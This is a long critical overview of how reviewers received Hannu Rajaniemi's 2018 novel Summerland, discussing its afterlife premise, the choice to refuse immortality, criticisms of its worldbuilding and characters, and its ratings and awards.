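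Elitist Book Reviews' *Review: Summerland* (2018) describes an afterlife that extends downward from the living world, with Summerland in the middle and a dark void at the bottom where anyone who goes deep enough dissolves. Ken MacLeod's endorsement, which John Jarrold published, is therefore close to literal: "both sides forget they have built on the abyss, which has not forgotten them." MacLeod blames both powers equally. Each has filled its part of the afterlife with busy souls, and because the Cullers hunt by activity, that success makes an attack more likely. The Cullers might also explain why the British found an empty city, although reviewers don't make that connection.

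MacLeod's word "forget" suggests that somebody once knew. Fantasy Literature says the prime minister seems to be keeping a major secret, and Goldschlager says Rachel uncovers a conspiracy that will expose the "darkest truths" about Summerland. The secret and the truths could well involve the Cullers, but neither reviewer says so.

The worst apparently does not happen. In Sheehan's account, Rachel sees a newspaper headline when everything is over, "LENIN'S GHOST SUGGESTS PEACE TALKS". Reviewers don't explain the offer, but two states that keep their dead in the same dangerous place have an obvious reason to stop fighting over it. Hilliard notes that the characters don't overthrow either government, as the heroes of a young adult dystopia would. They can only decide whether to have anything to do with the afterlives available to them.

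### Turning down the Ticket

In Hilliard's reading, nearly every important character decides to take part in neither system and hopes that a soul that fades goes somewhere better. Rachel disobeys orders more and more, but Hilliard says she never quite rejects Britain or its Summer City. Stalin goes much further. According to Rendle, he wants to destroy both the Summer City and the Presence so that death will mean something again, which would force the same refusal on everyone else.

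A good case for refusing starts with Britain's inability to deliver immortality, since a Ticket only postpones the end. A ghost can run out of vim, and the Cullers can reach it. Darabos points out in *Review of 'Summerland' on 'Goodreads'* that ghosts can also be murdered and have no second afterlife.

The system also uses people up. Old soul-stones make up the city's buildings. Shelf Awareness reports that Rachel's husband, Joe, a former captain in the Royal Aetheric Force, came back from the war with fragments of other souls embedded in him, which still keep him awake. Someone who moves into the Summer City benefits from this system and helps keep its rulers in power.

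The philosopher Bernard Williams made a more general argument against living forever in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). He discusses a woman in a Karel Čapek play who took an elixir and has been 42 years old for 300 years. Everything that could happen to someone of her character has already happened, and she has become bored and cold. Williams argues that if she keeps her character, she cannot escape the boredom. If her character changes enough to escape it, she has little reason to look forward to the life of whoever she becomes. Both conditions appear in the Summer City, in the commuters who carry on with their old jobs and the archive clerk whose face has worn away.

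But Williams also thought that death usually comes too early. His argument is a reason to leave the Summer City eventually rather than to stay out of it, and a ghost who has had enough can leave by not earning more vim.

Refusing the Ticket in the hope of something better faces the same difficulty. Let S be the value of a stay in the Summer City and F the value of whatever follows fading. Someone who refuses the Ticket gets F, while someone who accepts it gets S and then, after eventually fading, F as well. If F is the same in both cases, accepting is better whenever S is greater than zero, however good F may be.

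Refusing is justified, then, only if the stay is worse than nothing, as Goldschlager more or less thinks, or if fading late is worse than fading early. The clerk gives some support to the second claim. If ghosts wear away over the years, less of the person remains to go anywhere, and a ghost who changes gradually may never decide to leave. Someone who wants to make the choice with her mind intact should probably make it at the start. The argument is stronger against the Presence, because a soul that has merged may never fade separately, and so may give up F altogether.

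We don't know whether F is worth anything. The characters have slightly more reason for hope than we do, since they have already seen that the death of the body is not the end. Goldschlager found another kind of afterlife "vaguely hinted at" towards the end of the book. The name Summerland also fits this hope. Hilliard traces it to Theosophical and Wiccan ideas of a place where souls wait before reincarnation.

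However, if the luz stone and its memories stay behind when a person fades, as the abandoned stones in the city's buildings suggest, whoever reaches the next place will remember nothing. Optimism about fading also makes the Cullers hard to hate, because if fading leads somewhere better, they are sending their victims there.

Refusing both afterlives does nothing to improve either government. Hilliard observes that the novel seems to reject reform from within, even in democratic Britain. British citizens could demand a Ticket for everyone, a fair share of vim, or a rule that the dead must give up public office. The Summer City will only get worse if scrupulous people fade and leave it to the ambitious.

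Hilliard also thinks Rajaniemi has made the afterlives too easy to dismiss by putting such flawed governments in charge of them. Religions present life after death at its best, and he suspects that version would be more useful to examine. A reader who would decline a place in Queen Victoria's empire might accept one in a well-run afterlife that anyone could enter and leave.

The benefit of refusal is easier to see in Rachel's marriage. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found the book's emotional resolution in how she and Joe "face their failings in this life". Expecting to fade gives a couple a reason to have now the difficult conversation they could keep putting off if they expected decades of ectophone calls.

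### The missing riots

Hilliard finds it hard to believe that people would accept real death so calmly. He finds no dying person desperate to get a Ticket, no riots over who receives one, and no immigrants streaming into Britain in the hope of an afterlife. He thinks the near absence of this desire for life makes the novel "emotionally thin".

One can defend the main characters. Most of them work for the intelligence service and probably have Tickets, and kieralesley notes that anyone with a Ticket faces minimal existential threat. They do value their places in the afterlife, since fear of losing them helps stop Rachel's colleagues from investigating Bloom. Sheehan's impression was nearly the opposite of Hilliard's. He thought most of the living characters wanted to be dead so badly that "you'd think the place was made of ghost candy". Both reviewers could be right if the characters long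 for Summerland until they learn what is wrong with it.

Scott, a Goodreads reader, mentions that medical science has stalled in the novel's world because there seems little point in prolonging a life when the patient can cross over and telephone ten minutes later. This makes sense for people with Tickets, such as a duke. A dock worker without one would be dying of an illness that doctors had lost interest in curing, while his employer carried on running the docks from the next world. He would have every reason to riot. According to the publisher's blurb, in 1938 "death is no longer feared but exploited", but this worker would still have good reason to fear it.

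The government might keep the peace by letting everyone believe that good conduct will earn a Ticket. That could explain the lack of public unrest, but not why people die without protest. The defector who shoots himself without a Ticket shows that one man can prefer to fade, but he seems to have wanted to die from the start.

Hilliard's objection therefore holds for most of the population. It also weakens the argument for refusing, because characters who never much feared dying give up little when they turn down an afterlife. A character who was terrified of death and still declined would be far more persuasive. Darabos complains that nobody in the book dies and then appears in the afterlife, so the reader never meets a frightened new arrival whose relief might make them reconsider.

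### Does the premise make sense?

Kirkus Reviews could not see why only the British live in Summerland or why the dead need an economy, and suspected that the clever details were meant to hide "intractable flaws in the framework". Both questions have reasonable answers. The restriction is political, since Britain controls the Tickets, and the dead need an economy because they need vim. Barnes & Noble adds that people will always make new circumstances resemble the old status quo, which would explain why a ghost who can travel by thought still has an office.

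The scarcity of the Ticket remains a puzzle, especially since the Soviets managed to steal the radio that reached the dead.

Wolfe was still satisfied. He thought Rajaniemi had replaced the concepts of his earlier science fiction with those of spiritualism but worked out the details in much the same way. He concluded that "rules are rules". Yon agreed that everything unusual in the book follows logically from its premise.

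The mixture of real and invented people also bothered some readers. On Goodreads, the novelist K. J. Charles accepted the real spies but was jarred by a woman called Ann Veronica, the name of a Wells heroine, and a discoverer called Herbert West, the name of a doctor in Lovecraft who revives corpses. Alex Sarll, another reviewer there, wondered why Rajaniemi had renamed Wells when so many other real people keep their names. The most likely reason is that the plot gives the prime minister an illegitimate son who betrays the country, and an invented man can have any family the story needs. The allusion to Lovecraft's doctor also prepares readers for the ending.

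Darabos makes a more damaging claim, that the story would work the same without its fantastic elements. Ghosts ought to be impossible to follow or lock out, but the novel provides a countermeasure for each of their advantages. The claim fairly describes the chases and double-crosses, but it is less fair to Bloom, who would have no motive for treason if Britain had not offered him an afterlife he despises.

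Sheehan asks where the stakes come from when death is no longer the end. The reviewer in John Jarrold's *Library Journal Review for Hannu Rajaniemi's Summerland* (2018) answers that power becomes the most important commodity in both worlds. But death is still the end for anyone who fades, so the old stakes are mostly postponed.

### A small window on a large change

Publishers Weekly thought that Rajaniemi "never really gets into the consequences" of colonising the afterlife and of leaders who keep ruling after death. Fantasy Literature had much the same complaint about how the novel handles the impact of death no longer being permanent. A French StoryGraph reader with a review copy from ActuSF wondered whether life has value if death is not an end, and wished the novel had explored some of its questions further.

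Admirers can point to good details, such as the stalled progress of medicine and Rachel's dead mother, who nags her for not calling. Boing Boing also describes a society sinking into "existential malaise" at the prospect of permanent rule by dead elites. But that describes the society's mood, and the critics wanted to know about its institutions, including who inherits, who votes and who pays. The novel is only about 300 pages long and follows two intelligence officers, and Hilliard concludes that there isn't room to develop so many ideas. The critics are right that much is missing, though a longer book might have lost the pace that other readers enjoyed.

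### Too cold, or too easy?

Kirkus Reviews wanted "fewer smarts and more warmth". Sheehan found the coldness in the setting, where London has smoke, fresh dirt and the sting of gin, while the afterlife has "little more than mist and oddity". The novel's rules justify this contrast, because the dead barely perceive matter. Sheehan was not sure whether Rajaniemi meant the dead characters to outshine the living ones.

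Readers disagreed about the two leads. Rachel left Fantasy Literature's reviewer "cold and uninterested", but the same reviewer found Bloom "richly layered". A Goodreads reader named Philip liked Rachel but found Bloom so boring that he gave up 60 per cent of the way through. Shelf Awareness's reviewer wrote that Rachel "steals the show". The publisher's page quotes SFX magazine as finding "a rich emotional centre" in the book. Because these readers don't agree on which lead is dull, whether the book seems cold probably depends a good deal on the reader.

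The novel suffered somewhat by comparison with the Jean le Flambeur trilogy. Deighton thought readers needed only to suspend disbelief. Hilliard was a little disappointed that Rajaniemi was "going easy on us". Goldschlager had enjoyed the difficulty of *The Quantum Thief*, and found this book easy to grasp but "a slog". Darabos missed touches like the digitised mind that someone smuggles inside a chocolate sculpture in the earlier novel.

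Newcomers often found the novel difficult. One Goodreads reviewer, who writes as The Captain, considered giving up at least twice before the story "clicked". Barnes & Noble called the lack of guidance for readers "sometimes frustrating, but ultimately wise". Summerland is easier than Rajaniemi's earlier books, but those were very difficult. Kieralesley, who knew the earlier books, welcomed the change and called the novel "complex but more accessible".

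Critics also disagreed about the ending. Elitist Book Reviews thought it "awesome" but wanted more preparation for it and felt it left things open. Yon was pleased to find a resolution. Hilliard objected that it is hard to stay patient with the characters' marriages and doubts once an entire civilisation is in danger. Sarll saw the big revelations coming because they resembled *Wraith: The Oblivion*, a 1990s role-playing game about the dead that also has an abyss under its cities.

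### Verdicts, ratings and later reception

Tom Shippey, a scholar of medieval literature and Tolkien, wrote the warmest major review, in The Wall Street Journal (listed in Locus' *Blinks*, 2018). He called the novel "a masterpiece, set to be a classic", though not a comfortable one, and praised Rajaniemi as the "all-time great of unintended consequences". Book Marks, a site that collects and grades reviews, rates Shippey's review a "Rave". Rendle thought the novel was the best spy thriller he had read in years.

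The Guardian was also favourable. In the extract on the publisher's page, its reviewer says that Rajaniemi has changed subgenres while keeping "his trademark conceptual high jinks", and compares the plot to John le Carré's. The page misattributes two other quotations, crediting a Kirkus line to Locus and a Library Journal line to Kirkus. It also cuts off the Kirkus sentence before the complaint about warmth.

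Other reviews were more moderate. SFcrowsnest called the novel "solid and enjoyable", and Publishers Weekly called it "adroit if tangled". Fantasy Literature's reviewer liked the book but did not love it.

Ordinary readers' ratings were close to that last opinion. On Goodreads, 2,755 people had rated the novel by 6 June 2026, giving it an average of about 3.55 out of 5. About 54 per cent gave it four or five stars and 12 per cent gave it one or two. If the novel had mainly split readers into admirers and haters, more of them would have given it low ratings.

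Yon expected award nominations, but *Summerland* was not a finalist for the 2019 Hugo Award for best novel or on that year's Arthur C. Clarke Award shortlist. Hachette Australia's biography of Rajaniemi lists a Finnish prize for *The Quantum Thief* but none for *Summerland*. This is weak evidence about later prizes because the biography still describes *Summerland* as his most recent book.

In France, the defence ministry's digital library, Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense, holds the novel and files it under both crime and science fiction. Scholars seem to have paid it little attention. SF Encyclopedia gives the trilogy three paragraphs and *Summerland* one sentence, in which it describes Rajaniemi's rigour as "perhaps sweetened" in this novel.

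Several reviewers hoped for a sequel, and Shelf Awareness thought the book should have one. Rajaniemi's next novel, *Darkome* (2024), is instead a near-future thriller about implanted chips that make vaccines, and Deighton reports that it ends with the words "TO BE CONTINUED".
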